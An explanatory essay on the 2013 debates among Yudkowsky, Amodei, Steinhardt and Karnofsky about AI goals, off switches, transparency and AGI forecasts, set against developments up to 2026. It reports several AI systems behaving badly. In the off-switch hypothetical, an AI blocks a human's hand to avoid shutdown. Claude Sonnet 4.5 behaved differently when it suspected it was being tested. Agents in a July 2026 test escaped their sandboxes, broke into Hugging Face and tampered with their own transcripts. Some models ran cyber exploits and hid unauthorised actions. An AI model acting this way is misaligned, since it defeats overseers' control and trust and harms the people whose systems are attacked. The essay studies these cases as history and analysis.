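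Yudkowsky worried less about learned, opaque components than about systems that choose policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation. He worried most about systems whose policies cover changes to themselves. His example was a program that mutates its policies, tries them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best the last thousand times. He was fairly relaxed even about learned policies at the 2013 level of power, provided they did not govern self-modification. The same algorithms on a computer the size of the Moon would worry him much more.

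He drew the line there for two reasons. First, a system with a false belief makes bad predictions, so "reality bites back" and the rest of the system can detect the error. But if an error changes a tenth of a system's goals, no observation contradicts the new ones. Second, a test only covers the conditions it was run under. If 1,000 independent trials have all succeeded, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one fails is 1/(1,000 + 2), or about 0.1%. Yudkowsky accepted that sort of figure when the next trial comes from the same distribution. He expected it to become meaningless once an AI was much more capable than people, because conditions would then change drastically.

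Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way to get smiles. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it covers everything with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because such an AI would need a detailed understanding of what makes people smile, and they thought it strange that its goal should be so crude. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fully understand the difference between making people happy and producing smiling faces, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal.

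Amodei had a better objection. He argued that badly designed AIs would probably also have serious misconceptions about the world, and would fail before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an unsafe one could work too. That seems right, so Amodei's argument depends on the two kinds of fault usually occurring together.

The argument became most concrete when they discussed an off switch. Steinhardt proposed a program that regularly reads an input and always halts if the input is 1. Yudkowsky said this was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it, and that the mind would build itself a new machine without the property as soon as it could. He asked Steinhardt to imagine an AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible. If it has stacked four and could reach ten, blocking the hand moving towards the switch could let it stack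 six more. Steinhardt agreed that an AI with his halting rule would still block the hand. He thought the hard version of the problem was important but that researchers needed to solve several others first.

No developer of a leading AI system has since followed Yudkowsky's advice. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes methods, environments and datasets for training Claude, the company's language model, to be helpful, harmless and honest, along with work on the persona it should have. This approach seeks safety by further training a learned system, which is close to the late end of Steinhardt's scale. Nobody has built a comparable system Yudkowsky's way, so the two approaches can't be compared.

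Better evidence exists on whether test results hold under new conditions. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran it through 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in none of them, but that in more than 80% its output included a suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers then suppressed directions in the network's internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion. Suppressing some of these directions raised the misbehaviour rate to 8 or 9%, while changes in random directions had no such effect.

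*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the original tests had measured the model's awareness of being tested rather than its alignment. The case supports Yudkowsky's worry that good behaviour in tests may not continue outside them, but not the catastrophic version of it, because the altered model still did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

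### How hard is it to see inside?

Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Karnofsky split it into two questions, how hard transparency would be and how much people would want it without prompting from MIRI.

On the second question, Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers first look for algorithms that work and only later try to interpret them, and that if interpretation is hard, they give up and use the algorithm anyway. Steinhardt thought that getting a program to work already required some understanding of it, because nobody can do so without debugging. He said that larger systems would require more understanding, and that the tools for it would improve.

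Amodei argued that researchers already cared more about transparency than they had 20 or 30 years earlier, so the remaining gap might not be very wide. Yudkowsky compared it to the gap between existing charities and charities designed primarily to be transparent to GiveWell and only secondarily to be effective. Amodei said that some charities managed this, and Yudkowsky answered, "Right, so it's a huge gap."

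They also disagreed about what a person could learn by questioning a powerful AI. Yudkowsky imagined asking one for a protein-making facility to help cure malaria and getting a design that included a second, small AI, labelled a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought people would catch this by asking for the system's predictions with and without the extra part, since the two futures would eventually differ. Yudkowsky replied that somebody might have stopped the system from looking more than a year ahead, believing this was safer. He worried more generally that people could see inside the AI only by having it explain itself, so every explanation would come from a process with its own goals.

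Yudkowsky was mostly right about what researchers would prioritize. The 2015 Open Philanthropy notes describe work on transparency as fairly limited compared with work on accuracy. He did not foresee that large AI companies would later pay for teams to study the insides of their models, though those teams have found the work very hard. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main aim because anything close to it still seemed "far out of reach".

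Much of their effort in 2024 had gone into sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. They had predicted that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Turner and colleagues explain that even perfect features would leave a problem. Because the features all communicate through the same narrow channel, two that never interact in practice can look strongly connected in the weights.

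Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

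Amodei's optimism has some support too. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers learned something from inside the model that its behaviour had hidden, without asking the model to explain itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It averages many measurements of how small changes at a layer affect what follows. Their improved version sorts the layer's activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

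The interpretability company Goodfire goes much further and claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Henry notes that the company bases this on preliminary audits, and that its only trillion-scale example is a hand-picked part of a model.

These tools help little if nobody uses them. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By Henry's account, the investigators worked mainly from what the agents had written, some of which the agents had tampered with, and the published reports don't show anyone reading the model's internal activity. This is very close to the situation Yudkowsky feared, where people must rely on the system's own account of what it was doing.

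### Could a system answer questions without goals?

Steinhardt described a question-answering system to show where Amodei and Yudkowsky disagreed. The system would understand English well enough to turn a question into a precise logical and probabilistic form, then look up the answer in a large database. As Steinhardt understood them, Amodei thought people could plausibly build this, while Yudkowsky thought anything able to understand English as people do would need further kinds of reasoning that gave it goals.

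The example resembled real research. Open Philanthropy describes work by Steinhardt's adviser, Percy Liang, on programs that turned a question, such as where Barack Obama was born, into a database query and returned "Honolulu, HI".

Yudkowsky's answer was less absolute than the others expected. He thought a goal-free oracle might be possible but would take 50 more years of work than Friendly AI. He expected people and AIs to build AGI together, and he argued that a system without goals could not help design itself. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that compilers and proof assistants already helped programmers without having goals.

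Amodei also suggested that a system might search for good options internally while its only top-level aim was to print an answer on a screen. Yudkowsky said that having goals at a low level but not at a high one made no sense to him. Amodei concluded that they disagreed only about how long an oracle would take to build, but Yudkowsky had also rejected the design Amodei had just proposed.

Karnofsky preferred a planning tool, modelled on Google Maps, that would recommend steps that people could take or ignore. Yudkowsky thought this was less safe than an oracle because a planner already works towards goals and because people would follow its advice without understanding it.

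In the 2023 LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's views, Gwern judged that Amodei's picture had aged badly. Gwern took Amodei to have expected neural networks that had no particular goals, or that people could easily confine to answering questions by looking things up and manipulating symbols transparently. This is a little unfair, because the description of a database came from Steinhardt, who never said the system would be a neural network. Another commenter asked whether language models weren't roughly what Amodei had described, since they had turned out "more oracle like than we imagined". Gwern answered that nothing in a language model resembles looking up facts in a database.

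Gwern used "oracle" to mean a transparent mechanism, which a language model doesn't have. The commenter meant a system that answers questions and does not act, which fairly described most language models in 2023. By the commenter's definition, Yudkowsky's estimate was badly wrong. Within ten years of the meeting, and before anyone had a Friendly AI, people had systems that answered open-ended questions in plain English, and those systems had not needed to design themselves.

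The same commenter added that this was changing fast, and asked what would happen once developers used reinforcement learning to turn language models into proper agents. Developers have since done so. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code, work with other agents and speed up AI research itself. In the agreed summary of 2013, Steinhardt expected that AIs below human level would not have a huge effect on the development of later ones, which now looks wrong. Yudkowsky's expectation that goal-directed AIs would help to build their successors has proved much more accurate.

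His distinction between forming beliefs and choosing policies also looks right, although Amodei's example put the two in separate modules and a language model does not. It first learns to predict text, then learns to choose actions through further training of the same weights. The most serious trouble has come from models acting as agents. Lindsey reports that Claude and other models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

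None of this proves that the models have lasting goals of their own. The agents in the July incident were trying to do well on a test that people had set them, and Henry reports that they looked into altering their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. The goal of doing well on the test was enough to produce both the break-in and the tampering.

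## What changed in forecasts, expected routes and research plans

In 2013 and 2014, people at MIRI and FHI published forecasts, a survey of experts and two plans for MIRI's own work. These documents show little sign that the deep learning results had quickly changed views at either organization, though such a change should appear in them. Some LessWrong users saw that AlexNet mattered, but the busiest discussion described here was about Google buying a company.

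### Reactions on LessWrong

In a 2013 discussion of a MIRI report on how fast algorithms improve, one commenter called the ImageNet win by Hinton's team "the recent defining moment in computer vision". The commenter urged everyone interested in machine learning to read Hinton's main papers, and regretted that Hinton had never explained his whole vision in a book.

Kurzweil's work at Google attracted less interest. In May 2013 someone posted a link about it and asked for comments. The only commenter had noticed that Google's voice transcription had improved and wondered whether Kurzweil was the reason, but thought there was probably no connection. The commenter later withdrew the comment.

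While deep learning was still new, another user predicted that it would be "exactly as successful at achieving AGI as all previous latest things", and that in ten years it would be one more chapter in the standard AI textbook. The user admitted to judging only by the field's past fashions. Someone replied that the results looked better this time, and that the new methods could use far more computing power than earlier ones. The point about computing power was the stronger of the two, because a history of disappointments, though a sensible place to start, doesn't show whether a new method will stall on larger computers or keep improving.

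In January 2014, a month after DeepMind released its Atari paper, Google bought the company. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* (2014) put the price at $400 million and reported that DeepMind insisted that Google create an ethics board to oversee the safety of its AI. In the LessWrong thread *Google may be trying to take over the world*, which drew more than twenty replies, one commenter said they had been uneasy when Google hired Kurzweil because his popular books seemed too cheerful. The user who started the thread pointed out that Google was now buying "real experts" and asked whether anyone had politely talked to the company about not accidentally killing everyone.

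Several people answered that DeepMind already knew about the risk. Legg had discussed it with LessWrong in 2011, and Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's main donors, was associated with the company. FHI had also spoken to DeepMind about safety standards. One commenter hoped that Google would assign the new programmers to self-driving cars, which would delay an unfriendly AI. Another thought DeepMind's work on games was probably more relevant to AGI than OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed at AGI directly.

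A critic of MIRI argued in the thread that its warnings might apply to the kind of AI MIRI had in mind and not to AI in general. The critic compared MIRI to one of several teams designing nuclear power plants before any exist. That team warns that every plant will explode like a bomb unless it has a very fast control system. But the blueprints show that the other teams' reactors lose reactivity as they heat up, so they can't explode that way, and only the worried team's design lacks this property. Neural networks were an obvious test case, since MIRI had no plans to build one. However, the analogy assumes that an engineer can tell from a blueprint whether a design has the safety property, and nobody could do that with a trained network.

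A second thread, *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, drew about eight replies. One user had asked Legg for a follow-up to the 2011 interview, but he replied that the company was not talking to the media. The user posted the five questions anyway, including whether Legg's opinion of the risks had changed since 2011 and how far people at DeepMind and Google agreed with MIRI. Another user expected the ethics board to matter only if it caught the attention of Google's founders. Elsewhere on the site, someone suspected that the board would deal with ordinary matters, such as stopping drug companies' money from biasing medical search results.

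Yudkowsky expected outsiders to miss the significance of progress in AI. *Will AGI surprise the world?* quotes his prediction that the rest of society would not be able to tell the latest breakthrough from earlier publicity about Deep Blue or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. The press did notice the DeepMind purchase, and a *New York Times* blog linked to Legg's LessWrong interview, but the coverage focused largely on the ethics board.

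### Forecasts

Researchers at MIRI and FHI had just studied how badly people predict AI, which gave them a good reason not to change their forecasts after a single result. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Twenty-one of the 62 predictions by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts put it between 16 and 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala didn't find this surprising, since people forecast well when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI had ever had such feedback.

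They also separated progress that comes from steady work and money, which people can often forecast, from progress that needs a new insight, which they mostly can't. One of their examples of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem.

Armstrong and Sotala objected that forecasts based on computing power work only if AGI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often did not address this condition. AlexNet's success with a largely old design was some evidence that steady work could go further than people thought. But Armstrong and Sotala did not discuss neural networks, and they advised widening the uncertainty around every date.

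Muehlhauser reached a similar conclusion in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a LessWrong study guide, summarises his view as being that nobody should be confident that human-level AI will take less than 30 years, or confident that it will take more than a hundred. He doubted forecasts from hardware trends because software seemed to be a substantial bottleneck. AlexNet was evidence against such a bottleneck, at least for vision.

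The widest disagreement was inside MIRI. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that his median date for an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement of an AI, was around 2035, and that the median date of Carl Shulman, another MIRI researcher, was around 2080. Yudkowsky had not known they were so far apart. When a reader asked how he had calculated his date, he said he might remove the dates, because trying to time the event was "a huge distraction".

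Shulman gave his reasons on LessWrong. He expected hardware progress to slow as components approached the size of atoms. He also thought that big innovations in games, speech and vision were not coming much faster than before, and that the trends implied decades of work even on tasks far easier than AGI. He relied partly on an informal survey by Hanson, who asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in 20 years. Many answered 10% or less. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years.

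The calculation fails if the pace changes, and the pace had just changed in vision, where AlexNet made over a third fewer errors than the runner-up. Shulman agreed that machine learning had "been on a roll" but thought its contribution should show up in the performance figures for particular tasks. That standard was reasonable, and it made vision the weakest part of his argument.

Yudkowsky's reply mentioned machine learning but not AlexNet. He wrote that if AGI took until 2120, he would have to conclude that computer chips had stopped improving, academic AI had stagnated, and the machine learning methods that stock traders were developing had levelled off, stayed secret or never become general.

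MIRI's published transcript of the October 2013 meeting includes two more dates. Yudkowsky mentioned an AGI project "30 years from now", but only as an example of a developer who would be too late to help, so it was hardly a forecast. Amodei guessed that somebody, probably Google, would build his hypothetical vision module within 10 or 20 years, but did not explain the figure.

Amodei's guess was about right. By 2023, ten years later, general-purpose models could answer questions about ordinary photographs, though they still made mistakes that people would not. It is too early to judge the AGI forecasts. In December 2026, the best systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they can't yet do most human jobs. Yudkowsky's forecast of 2035 and Legg's of 2028, which was made before all of these results, look far more plausible than Shulman's of 2080.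 The habitual prediction that AI was 15 to 25 years away, which some people laughed at, gave 2027 to 2037 in 2012 and may turn out to be about right.

MIRI's researchers have since come to expect AGI much sooner than Muehlhauser's cautious post suggested, though this change was not visible in 2013. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* explains why they consider five or ten years more likely than thirty, while warning that full solutions in AI can arrive surprisingly early or late.

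### Expected routes to AGI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that FHI ran in the months after AlexNet's win. The survey asked four groups by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives the median answers.

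| Group | Asked in | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
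| The 100 most cited AI researchers | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All groups | | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined dates are weighted towards the answers of AGI enthusiasts, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences the first two groups came from, so many of those respondents knew who was running the survey. The 100 most cited researchers are probably the best guide to the field, but only 29 of them answered.

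These dates hardly differ from older ones. In a survey of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference, the median date for an even chance of passing the Turing test was 2040, the same as the Oxford groups gave for high-level machine intelligence after AlexNet. FHI's 2011 conference had produced a median of 2050. The questions and samples differed, so a shift of a few years could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

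Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and let people choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine models of several mental abilities in one system, and algorithms from computational neuroscience each got 42.0%. AlexNet's three main ingredients got somewhat less support than these approaches based on the study of the mind and brain, with 39.6% choosing artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware and 35.5% large datasets.

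Overall, 29.0% of respondents chose whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain in software. The share was 46% in the AGI group, but none of the most cited researchers chose it. It was the only approach on which the groups differed significantly. Respondents' choice of approach had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave for AGI, so those who favoured neural networks did not noticeably expect it sooner.

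Bostrom used the survey in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the risks of AI far more capable than people. According to the study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he thought such polls were probably inaccurate but still showed that the prospect deserved attention. The draft was nearly complete by October 2013, so the Atari paper came too late to shape the book's main argument. His chapter on routes to superintelligence starts with AI written by people and whole brain emulation, and he judged that AI would plausibly get there first. He treated neural networks mainly as one family of statistical methods among several. This fairly described the field before 2012, but it gave readers little reason to expect that one family would soon dominate.

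### MIRI's research plans

MIRI changed direction in early 2013, but not because of deep learning. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) announced that, after planning sessions between January and March, MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Muehlhauser gave three reasons for preferring this to strategic research, such as forecasting and studying which policies would help: few people could do strategic research well, Yudkowsky was already the leading figure on the technical side of Friendly AI, and mathematicians would work on a clearly stated problem even if they did not share MIRI's worries. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours. The plan doesn't mention deep learning or any other recent advance in AI.

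One of MIRI's problems, the Löbian obstacle, concerns an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose the AI reasons in a formal system $T$ and accepts a new version of itself only after proving that the new version will act safely. It can't check every future action in advance, so it needs a general rule: if the new version, also using $T$, proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe. Löb's theorem gets in the way:

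$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

Here $\Box P$ is the statement that $T$ proves $P$, and $T \vdash P$ means that $T$ does prove $P$. If the AI could prove the rule for the statement "this action is safe", it could also prove the statement itself, even for a disastrous action. The AI can safely trust a new version that uses a weaker system, but after many such rewrites it would have very little reasoning power left.

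At a workshop in November 2012, four people found a partial way around a related limit, Tarski's theorem that a rich enough formal language can't define its own truth. They replaced truth with probability, so that a system could describe its own degrees of belief almost exactly. The result encouraged MIRI to plan a series of workshops at about $5,000 each. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that by the end of 2013, 227 people had sent serious applications and 23 promising applicants had attended. By that measure, the plan was working. But this mathematics had no direct use for a system like AlexNet, because AlexNet did not reason by proof and nobody could write down a statement of what its 60 million weights would do.

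Muehlhauser thought a "massive kluge" of machine learning was probably the easiest route to AGI, so he knew that AGI might not look like the systems in these theorems. At the October meeting, he defended the plan partly by arguing that nobody else would make technical progress on safety. He added that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build a Friendly AI, such as how many nearly friendly designs would be worse than an AI that ignored people.

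This defence does not resolve the problem that others could build the kluge first, in which case a safe design would arrive too late to help. In a LessWrong discussion from around the same time, Muehlhauser conceded that the chances of a non-profit building Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI looked "pretty slim", and said MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. He hoped to learn how hard the problem was and which parts others, perhaps including Google, could take on. The critic he was answering thought MIRI should spend more on public debate about strategy, since much of what its researchers knew had never been written down.

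The Atari paper and the DeepMind purchase did not change MIRI's plan. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (June 2014) announced more technical research and less of everything else. Muehlhauser, giving largely the same reasons as before, wrote that events since April 2013 had increased his confidence that MIRI was "headed in the right direction".

By 2015 MIRI was openly discussing deep learning as an example of the danger. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) observes that researchers were improving deep neural networks without a theory of why they worked or a solid understanding of what went on inside them. MIRI's answer was to look for problems that nobody could solve even in a much easier form. One example was writing a program to make as much diamond as possible, given a computer the size of Jupiter. With that much power, a program could do very well on vision tests by trying every possible model of the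 test and keeping those that predicted its scores, without examining their contents. But to make diamond, the program would have to find the carbon atoms inside its own model of the world and count them, and no one knew how to make a program do this, however fast the computer.

*MIRI's Approach* claims that solutions to problems like this would help with AI of any design. If that was true, MIRI had no need to react to AlexNet or DeepMind, since it didn't matter which method won. *MIRI's Approach* supports the claim with the example of chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly, and 46 years later a practical program beat the world champion. But neural networks had advanced without a comparable theory, and a theory that fits every design may be too abstract to fix the design people use.

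A LessWrong user asked in 2016 whether MIRI should rethink its approach, having come to think that Yudkowsky was "probably wrong to bet against" neural networks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had by then beaten one of the world's best players. The first person to reply didn't defend the bet, but said MIRI was always going to be at a disadvantage because it had little money and could consider only designs that it could make predictably safe, while its competitors could pursue capability alone. This person had opposed MIRI's move into AI research from the start, but knew of only one other reasonably developed approach and was sceptical of that too. It was the work of Paul Christiano, who had taken part in MIRI's early workshops and was now designing safety methods meant to suit almost any kind of AI.

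Another participant suggested that MIRI should study how modern neural networks behave on unfamiliar data and work out which parts of Friendliness the networks would make easier or harder. The reply was, roughly, "If they did that, then what?" MIRI would have to persuade neural network researchers to work on the hard parts, but it had spent years building its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists instead. MIRI's change of direction in 2013 had been cheap, at $5,000 a workshop, but by 2016 it was hard to reverse.
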